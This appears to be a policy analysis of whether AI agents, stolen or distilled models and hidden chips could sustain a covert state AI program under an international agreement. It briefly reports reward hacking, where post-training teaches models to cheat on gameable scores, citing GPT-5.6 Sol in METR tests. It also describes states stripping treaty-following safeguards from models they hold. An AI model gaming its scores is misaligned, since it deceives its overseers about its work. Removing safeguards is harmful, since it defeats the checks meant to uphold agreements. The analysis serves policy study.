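A state could steal a closed model of the highest quality, perhaps one that its developer had kept for internal use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND research organization, compares model weights with algorithmic insights as targets for theft. A model's weights are a digital file that a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, are much harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

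Stolen weights would give a covert program an agent that could replace or assist experts as far as its abilities allowed. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model. Stolen insights would supply some of what the missing experts know, such as which methods a company had tried and found useful. Neither would supply the experience of running a large project, which the Soviet bomb designers could not get from stolen plans either.

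RAND's experts rated threats from spies and informants as highly feasible even for adversaries with few resources. Protecting against the most capable states would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and a company might need its government's help to arrange some of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than guarding model weights would.

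As long as the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best commercial models, a state gains little by stealing a model that is already on sale. It also risks the victim discovering the theft and asking what the model was for. The gain would be larger if companies had much stronger unreleased models. An agreement might create that situation, because companies could be storing advanced models they were no longer allowed to deploy.

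### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, falls between buying access and stealing weights. The developer controls the resulting weights but depends on the supplier while collecting the answers.

American companies complain that others already distill their models on a large scale without permission. Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of this in February. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's complaints to Microsoft that Chinese firms were distilling its models, and mentions an October report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying, so these accusations need more evidence than the companies' word.

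ByteDance offers some indirect evidence that distillation saves time. Neither Anthropic's accusations nor The Information's report named it as an offender. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

If distillation helps explain why open-weight models stay so close to closed ones, open-weight models would lose that help once an agreement stopped companies from releasing better closed models. A covert program could still distill the models that remained on sale, but it would have to sustain a heavy flow of requests to a supplier that was looking for this pattern. Distillation would bring the program's own model closer to the ones on sale, but surpassing them would take original research.

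### Why post-training still takes experts

A program might use post-training to improve the agents it could get. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, a model with 3 trillion parameters that Moonshot had released in July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The largest improvements came in tasks with repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision, which also make up much of AI research. On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

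A common form of post-training works by trial and error. Developers give the model many tasks and let it attempt each one several times. A program scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make the behavior in successful attempts more likely. To train a research agent this way, a covert program would need a strong base model, a supply of suitable tasks, computing power and some people who knew how to run the training.

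The base model has to succeed at least occasionally, or it will have no good attempts to learn from. Open-weight models can probably do this on most engineering tasks. They are less likely to succeed at inventing new methods, which even the best closed models have done badly.

The tasks need results that a computer can check, and good tasks take a lot of work to make. People spent about 30 hours on each TasteVal task. At that rate, a set of 1,000 tasks would take 30,000 hours, or 15 people working for a year. Agents could help write the tasks, but someone would have to make sure that the scores rewarded real progress. When a model can raise its score by cheating, post-training teaches it to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in METR's tests shows that even a leading company has trouble preventing this.

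Research tasks also use a lot of computing, because the agent has to run experiments before anyone can score it. If each of the 1,000 tasks took eight attempts and each attempt used 40 hours of chip time, as on TasteVal, a single pass through the tasks would take 320,000 chip-hours. A program with 1,000 chips would need about 13 days, not counting the chips that ran the agent itself or updated its parameters. Shorter tasks would use less computing, but the agent would learn less from them about planning long projects.

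A program also needs experts to choose the tasks, notice when rising scores no longer reflect better work, and find out why a training run has gone wrong. Agents can do part of this when people have already prepared the data and the scoring, but in Epoch AI's test they made little or no progress in developing a better post-training method. A program without experts would therefore have to rely on agents for work they were not yet good enough to do.

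Post-training could still ease the shortage of experts for a state with a few specialists. They would have to produce an improved agent only once, and the program could then run as many copies as its chips allowed. Five or ten specialists might make up for a shortage of fifty. A state with no such specialists would have to use open-weight models more or less as their developers released them.

### What an agreement would freeze

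An agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues would stop or at least slow the improvement of lawful agents, but it could not take back models that people had already downloaded. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Some of these copies would be better than anything a state could lawfully train. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four to six times the draft's ceiling. Neither is still among the best open-weight models. A state that kept copies of the best ones would have agents roughly as good as those its rivals could lawfully use. They would be a few months behind, but that gap would stop growing.

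The signing date therefore matters a great deal. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, a one-year delay would leave a cheating state with agents that can do tasks about 4.5 times as long. An agreement that took effect before agents could replace experts would preserve the talent limit for much longer than one that took effect afterwards. Governments could get part of the benefit before an agreement by restricting the release of new open-weight models, but they would lose the models' advantages for privacy, competition and safety research. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban this summer and decided against it.

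### Models that refuse to break treaties

Several researchers have proposed training AI models to uphold the agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest training AI systems to follow a set of agreed principles, including one to refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research and substantial effort, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, because it would require solving much of the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

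*Treaty-Following AI* develops the idea in legal detail, defining a treaty-following agent as one that generally carries out its user's instructions but refuses actions that would violate a designated treaty. States would write the treaty with such agents in mind and agree on how the agents should interpret it. Training the agents would build on existing methods, since companies already train models to follow written principles. If the approach worked, a state could show that its agents would follow the treaty without letting inspectors read all its instructions to the agents.

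The proposal is hard to apply to AI research because an agent asked to fix a bug in training software often cannot tell whether the software is for a small permitted run or a large forbidden one. Refusing whenever it was unsure would obstruct a lot of lawful work, while helping in those cases would give a covert program most of the help it wanted. A company that hosts the model can judge this better because it can see a customer's requests over time.

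A more basic objection is that a state can alter any model whose weights it holds. AISI notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and a refusal to break treaties would be one of those safeguards. A state could do the same to models it had stolen or built itself. It could deploy treaty-following agents in all its declared facilities and use an altered copy in the secret one. *Treaty-Following AI* deals with agents that states openly deploy, and its proposal could be useful for those. The proposal would also make commercial access less useful to a cheater, since the supplier keeps control of the weights.

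A cheating state could also avoid treaty-following models by using ones released before the treaty. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is already public and was not trained to enforce such an agreement. If the agreement slowed the progress of later models, the state would lose little by using older ones.

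## Models of AI labor when chips are few

A state that has obtained good agents still needs chips, both to run the agents and to test their ideas. If extra research labor can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, a covert program might make a lot of progress with a small hidden stock of chips. If it can't, the shortage of chips would hold the program back even though agents could replace the missing experts. Economists have a standard equation for how well one input can substitute for another, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI since 2025.

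### Labor as a substitute for chips

The equation is a production function, which relates the inputs of a process to its output:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, whether people or agents supply it. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input caps output.

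Suppose a is 0.5 and a program starts with one unit of compute and one unit of labor, which gives an output of 1. Agents then raise its labor to 100 units while its chips stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1:

Y = [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/100]^(−1) ≈ 2

With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5:

Y = [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10]^2 ≈ 30

The same hundredfold increase in labor doubles output in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other. Values in between also matter:

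| Elasticity | Output with 10 units of labor | With 100 units | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

A program with many agents but few chips would therefore do well if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is high, and soon stall if it is low. But a covert program short of experts starts with too little labor, so agents help it even when the elasticity is low. With one unit of compute, only 0.1 units of labor and an elasticity of 0.5, output is 0.18. Agents that bring labor up to one unit multiply output by 5.5. A further hundredfold increase in labor only doubles output.

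Adding agents stops raising output sooner when chips are scarcer. With 0.1 units of compute and the same elasticity, one unit of labor gives an output of 0.18, and 100 units give only 0.20. A program with so few chips has little use for a large staff, human or AI, so the talent limit would constrain it less even without agents.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI companies. They used the fact that AI staff have become much more expensive relative to computing. A company that can easily swap one for the other should respond by using a lot more computing per employee. In their baseline model:

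ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage, p is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity. They fitted the equation to 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which means companies use about six times as much computing per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing. With this elasticity, a hundredfold increase in labor would raise output to about 35 in the example above.

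Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because researchers who work on larger models may need larger experiments. They replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

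The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computing and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could easily replace labor. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share on experiments even as their relative price rose, labor probably can't easily replace them.

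The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

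The baseline estimate uses better data than the second estimate but is less stable. It falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1 between complements and substitutes, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. With data from 2020 onward, it is 1.49, but the margin of error includes values below 1. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

Neither estimate measures AI agents directly. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research labor before 2025, so their data covers companies that hired people and bought chips at the same time. No company in the data suddenly had a hundred times as much labor with the same number of chips.

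The second version counts experiments relative to the size of the models a company trains, so a covert program with few chips could still run enough experiments if it trained smaller models. With a tenth of a large company's chips, and models trained with a tenth of the computing, it could run as many near-full-size tests as the company, though its models would be weaker. If it tried to match the company's largest models, it could run far fewer of these tests.

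### Whether the bottleneck comes early or late

Much of this work comes from a debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, treats a shortage of computing power as one of the strongest objections to this idea and responds to that objection.

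Someone who thinks AI assistants can replace scarce experts can accept that compute and labor are complements and still argue that chips would cap output only at a high level. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, unlimited labor could raise output sixteenfold before chips stopped further growth. That cap might never matter to a covert program that only wanted to replace fifty missing experts.

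Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention that researchers can design and select their experiments more carefully, and use small ones to prepare large ones. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results support this, since Claude Opus 5.5 typically matched the best human expert with less than half the chip time. A production function that only counts workers leaves out this gain because it treats a better researcher as more of the same labor. But ideas eventually need testing at scale, and careful design can't eliminate the chip time those tests require.

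*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates experiment compute, the inference compute that runs agents, and the compute that trains the final model. A shortage of any of these can slow research, and the paper treats human labor and data as further possible bottlenecks. If a program adds inference compute much faster than it adds staff, and agents can help with only some parts of research, each extra agent contributes less. A program could have enough chips to run its experiments but still be delayed because only one person can interpret the results.

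*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides progress in AI agents into efficiency gains, which let the same chips supply more AI labor, and capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. Its model treats research tasks as complements, so being very good at one cannot make up for neglecting another. A covert program with no experts would need capability gains first, because running twice as many agents doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. A program with a few experts and a small stock of chips would benefit from both. The model excludes experiment compute, so it covers only how far AI labor can replace human labor.

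### Which ideas need large experiments

Studies of past innovations give a more concrete idea of how many chips research takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated how much computing the developers had used and how fast their hardware was.

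Scher cites this analysis for its finding that eight H100s were enough for about half the innovations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep twice that many outside monitored facilities. A cap on total computing equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would also have allowed half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

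The computing needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year. If that continued, such an innovation would take 32 times as much computing in five years. The catalog also contains only ideas good enough for a leading model, so it leaves out the computing a program has to spend on ideas that fail.

Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, measures how much individual innovations contributed. The largest gains came from innovations that help more as models grow. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

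The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which lists the study's main findings, these two innovations account for 91 percent of the total efficiency gain at a training scale of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the other innovations the researchers tested helped equally at every scale, but together they improved efficiency less than tenfold.

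Small tests can hide the value of an idea. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. Its developers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits were not obvious. It became important once models grew. Layer normalization, which makes training more stable, had already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still used. A program limited to small experiments could find techniques that already help small models but might discard those that mainly help larger ones.

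Whether this would protect an agreement depends on how many chips a cheater has. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about a year to perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower end of what a state might hide at 10,000 chips, which would need about 14 hours. A small private group would struggle to see effects that appear only at that scale, but a covert state program could test for them repeatedly. It would fall behind only on innovations that help at scales larger than it can run. Both of Gundlach and colleagues' major innovations are also public, so nobody has to rediscover them.

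### The chips that agents use

Agents and experiments draw on the same limited supply of chips. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 1,200 chip-hours, or 50 H100s running continuously. Agents for 500 researchers would then take 25,000 chips, which is 5 percent of a hidden stock of 500,000 or 25 percent of one of 100,000. A program with 10,000 chips could not support 500 researchers at this rate, but it could support 50, who would need 2,500 chips.

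These are rough upper estimates, because the $2,400 is based on list prices, which exceed the cost of running the models. If running them cost a third as much, 500 researchers would need about 8,300 chips. However, a covert program might get less from each chip than OpenAI does, because agents are still bad at writing the software that serves models efficiently.

The best way to divide the chips depends on the elasticity. Imagine a program with no human researchers and one unit of chips, which it can use for experiments or for agents. If all its chips ran agents, they would supply m units of labor. With a still at 0.5, the division that gives the most output is:

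agents' chips / experiments' chips = m^(σ − 1)

When m is 1, the program should split its chips equally whatever the elasticity. If better models raise m to 100, the program should cut the agents' share to about 9 percent when the elasticity is 0.5, because it has more labor than its experiments can use, and raise it to 99 percent when the elasticity is 2. Inspectors who found a hidden data center might therefore see mostly experiments or mostly agents, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

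This also limits how rich in agents a program can be when it is poor in chips. Once agents do all the research, a program with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the experiments and labor. In this production function, its output falls to a tenth at any elasticity. The rate of progress may fall by less, because parallel researchers often duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.78, a tenfold cut in chips would slow progress about sixfold.

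### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most developed public model of a covert AI program comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lawful companies keep improving their models in monitored data centers, and all AI research becomes public. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that governments will take it.

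Plan A allows much more AI development than the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a covert project under Plan A has to compete with lawful companies that are also advancing. The deal fails if the covert project can reach an intelligence explosion while those companies keep to the deal's limits.

The model starts with the number of chips China could hide. The AI Futures Project estimated that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing (80 percent confidence interval), according to a reader who quoted the estimate in the comments on the group's list of open research questions. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both governments act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

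In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world stock. That is at least five times the covert stock that *How to Catch a GPU* estimates nobody could rule out in 2026, mainly because the scenario assumes a far larger world stock.

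Other sources describe the hidden share slightly differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and the other 1.5 percent could stay hidden. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put about 99 percent of AI computing in large data centers that governments could declare. These differences matter less than they seem, because a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would be tiny beside the lawful industry.

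Alexander reports the group's estimate that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. The main reason is the shortage of chips. About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario are used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has in the 500,000-chip branch.

*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of open research questions (Larsen 2026), explains how the group estimates the delay caused by having fewer chips. Its best guess is that ten times less research computing makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

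Suppose the rule also holds for a second factor of ten. A project with a hundredth of a leading project's chips would then be 36 times slower. If the explosion took four months at full speed, it would take the covert project 12 years, or between about 4 and 21 years using the ends of the interval. The four-month figure is invented, and nobody knows whether the rule holds over such a large gap. But the example shows how the group could arrive at more than a decade, and that the lower end of its own range is much less reassuring.

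The group attributes the covert project's slow pace to a lack of chips, not a lack of researchers. If that is right, replacing missing experts with agents would not by itself bring an intelligence explosion close, though the experts would still matter earlier on. Asked about a world that had stopped making AI chips, one author imagined a covert project that had spent ten years improving its algorithms and was still a few years from fully automating its research. During those years, the project's speed would depend largely on its human researchers and whatever agents could add to their work.

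### Algorithms that leak

Hidden chips can do more work as algorithms improve. If a covert project could use all of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, after four years its 500,000 chips would do as much work as about 40 million chips running the original algorithms. The total research transparency that Plan A requires would make it even easier for the project to copy these improvements.

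One proposal is to let lawful AI advance mainly by adding chips while regulators hold back better algorithms because, as one of its proponents put it, algorithms spread to covert projects but computing does not. Larsen also asks how governments could encourage innovations that work well only at large scale, which would help lawful projects much more than a covert one. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such innovations exist and have been important. But a covert project with 500,000 chips is large by past standards, so it would benefit from any innovation that does not need far more chips.

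Copying existing AI models also takes skilled labor. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute. Even so, Epoch AI thinks copying probably does not let companies with less compute close the gap. Skilled people did the copying in both examples, and a covert program would need such people too, because AI agents are still unreliable at this work.

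A covert project could also gain from lawful companies' progress through theft and distillation. In the scenario, lawful companies wait until January 2030 to resume scaling up, by which time they are confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights. Larsen cautions that it may take longer to find out whether theft is preventable, and that the group still needs better ways to bound what a covert project could gain from distillation.

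### Objections and replies

Several critics think the model relies too much on large numbers of chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research. The reader who quoted the estimate of China's hidden chips took the group's median estimate to be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the human brain's computing power to be about 10^15 operations per second. On those figures, the hidden chips could run more than a million brains' worth of computing if anyone knew how to use them as efficiently as a brain uses its computing power.

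An author replied that the 1.5 million figure did not account for detection. The reader was not satisfied, because the quoted estimate already assumed that the United States had no unambiguous evidence.

A reply in the online discussion *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden improvements in architecture that work with far less than frontier computing have been rare, and that they would be more worrying if Plan A increased the effort to find them. This argument is reasonable when people do the research, but it is weaker if agents let a covert project try many more ideas, since more attempts could produce more of these rare successes. Agents also currently do best at small experiments.

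Other critics accept that chips matter most but object that Plan A builds too many. Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen thinks a version of Plan A that limits chips more and algorithms less is worth developing, partly because it would be easier to enforce. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) have since proposed a similar interim measure, under which companies would shift computing from improving AI to serving customers and to safety research. Their rough estimate is that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

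One commenter would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, destroying many existing chips and the machines that make new ones. An author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world that had given up advanced chips, while it would give a state little advantage if lawful companies had hundreds of millions. How dangerous a covert program is therefore depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do, as well as on the program's own experts, agents and chips.

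The same commenter pointed out that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed more than a decade would have to replace its chips at least twice while inspectors watched the chip factories. A five-year lifetime would matter much less to a state that only wanted to adapt an existing model, because 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit on a training run, in about three days.

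## Forecasts of how fast the need for experts will fall

In the fastest published forecasts, AI becomes able to replace the human researchers at a leading AI company in 2027. More cautious forecasters think 2028 or later is more likely. A covert program would reach that point later, because it would have to wait for models of the same quality. An agreement that stopped AI progress early enough might prevent the program from ever reaching it.

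### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would keep for coding even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

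Both definitions compare AI working alone with people working without AI, so they are useful for judging the talent limit. A program with an Automated Coder and no engineers could write software about as well as a leading company's engineers once did without AI, if it had enough chips to run the model.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median); early 2032 (Eli Lifland's) |
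| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April; Brendan Halstead gave 60 percent by January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50 percent before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They therefore show how good agents might be when an agreement takes effect, but they don't apply to the years after it.

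The dates moved in April mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the task length that an Automated Coder must handle with 80 percent reliability from three years of human work to one.

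A year of work is about 2,000 hours, and METR put the 80 percent horizon of the best public models at about 1.5 hours in May. Going from 1.5 hours to 2,000 takes more than ten doublings, or about three and a half years at four months each, which would put the Automated Coder in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 therefore depends on the doublings getting faster, and forecasters strongly disagree about how much they will.

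### How the model works

In August the AI Futures Project adopted a method that depends less on this question. Its starting point is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to go = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which put the milestone about 21 months away, in roughly May 2028.

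The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Based on METR's study of developers, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, which would move the date to spring 2030. The doubling time is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of only about two months. But the earlier figure came from a group of especially heavy users, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

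The group also used two other methods. One extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the group's guess of how much it would earn when it had an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model.

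In the full model, AI automates research taste after coding. The model includes two estimates: how quickly AI's taste improves as AI systems become more capable, and how far the best human researchers are ahead of typical ones. The authors' median estimates put the best researchers' taste at about four times the median researcher's. Lifland raised both estimates after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, whose evaluation found Claude Opus 5 about equal to human experts on research tasks with checkable results.

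Lifland and Halstead both set their own forecasts later than the model's. Lifland worried about unknown errors and a shortage of training data. Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly because unreliable or misaligned agents might limit the gains from greater technical skill.

### Why the forecasts jumped in November

The group also compares actual progress with its *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

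METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

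They then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speedup in May gave a later date.

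All these methods rely on evidence from one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence is also less precise than a doubling suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

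### How much faster the researchers are

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiment compute. If the two are equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, labor has to grow by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 12 in informal polls.

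A tenfold speedup would let a few experts do far more work, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that it is real. In the model Tadepalli uses, even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. The median answer in OpenAI's survey of its researchers, 40 percent of headcount, implies a speedup of only about 1.3. That figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already added, because the survey compared current agents with that older model, but it is still far below ten.

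Tadepalli thinks experiment compute explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labor does. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in public rankings, although its internal models had seemed weaker. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that AI assistance does not yet determine which company leads.

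This is a serious objection to the 2027 dates, and it matters even more for a covert program. If half of Anthropic's speedup came from extra chips, a program with a small, fixed stock of chips would not get that half by copying Anthropic's agents.

Tadepalli's essay mainly disputes that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 and gives no date for automated research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI down.

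OpenAI aims to build a system by March 2028 that can run independent research projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, but it expects the system to work under human supervision, so it could meet its goal with an AI that still needs experts to oversee it.

### From automation to headcount

Suppose a project needs 500 experts without AI, roughly the number that OpenAI credited on GPT-5. If agents do a share s of the work, the project needs:

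experts = 500 × (1 − s)

| Share of work done by agents | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| 46 percent | 270 |
| 90 percent | 50 |
| 99 percent | 5 |

Raising the share of work done by agents from 90 to 99 percent cuts the staff by a factor of ten, the same factor as going from zero to 90 percent. A program that needs 270 experts is still large, so the limited supply of experts would remain an obstacle until agents could do nearly all the work.

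The formula leaves out the time people spend checking agents' work. If checking took 5 percent as long as doing the work by hand, the project would need about 30 experts instead of 5 at 99 percent automation.

It also treats research as one job. Suppose 450 of the experts do work that agents can take over almost completely, and the other 50 write the software that serves models. If agents do 99 percent of the first group's work, that group shrinks to about 5 people. If they do only 25 percent of the second group's work, it shrinks to about 38. Agents would then do over 90 percent of all the work, but nearly nine-tenths of the remaining experts would be writing serving software. Better agents for the other jobs would barely reduce the total, because it can't fall below the number of experts still needed for the least automated job.

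Some minimum staffing needs are easier to avoid than others. A program could serve its models with public software and accept wasting some of its chips, but it would be harder to do without someone who can tell whether a research direction is working. A small staff also has practical limits. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, and five people may not know enough between them to cover every job.

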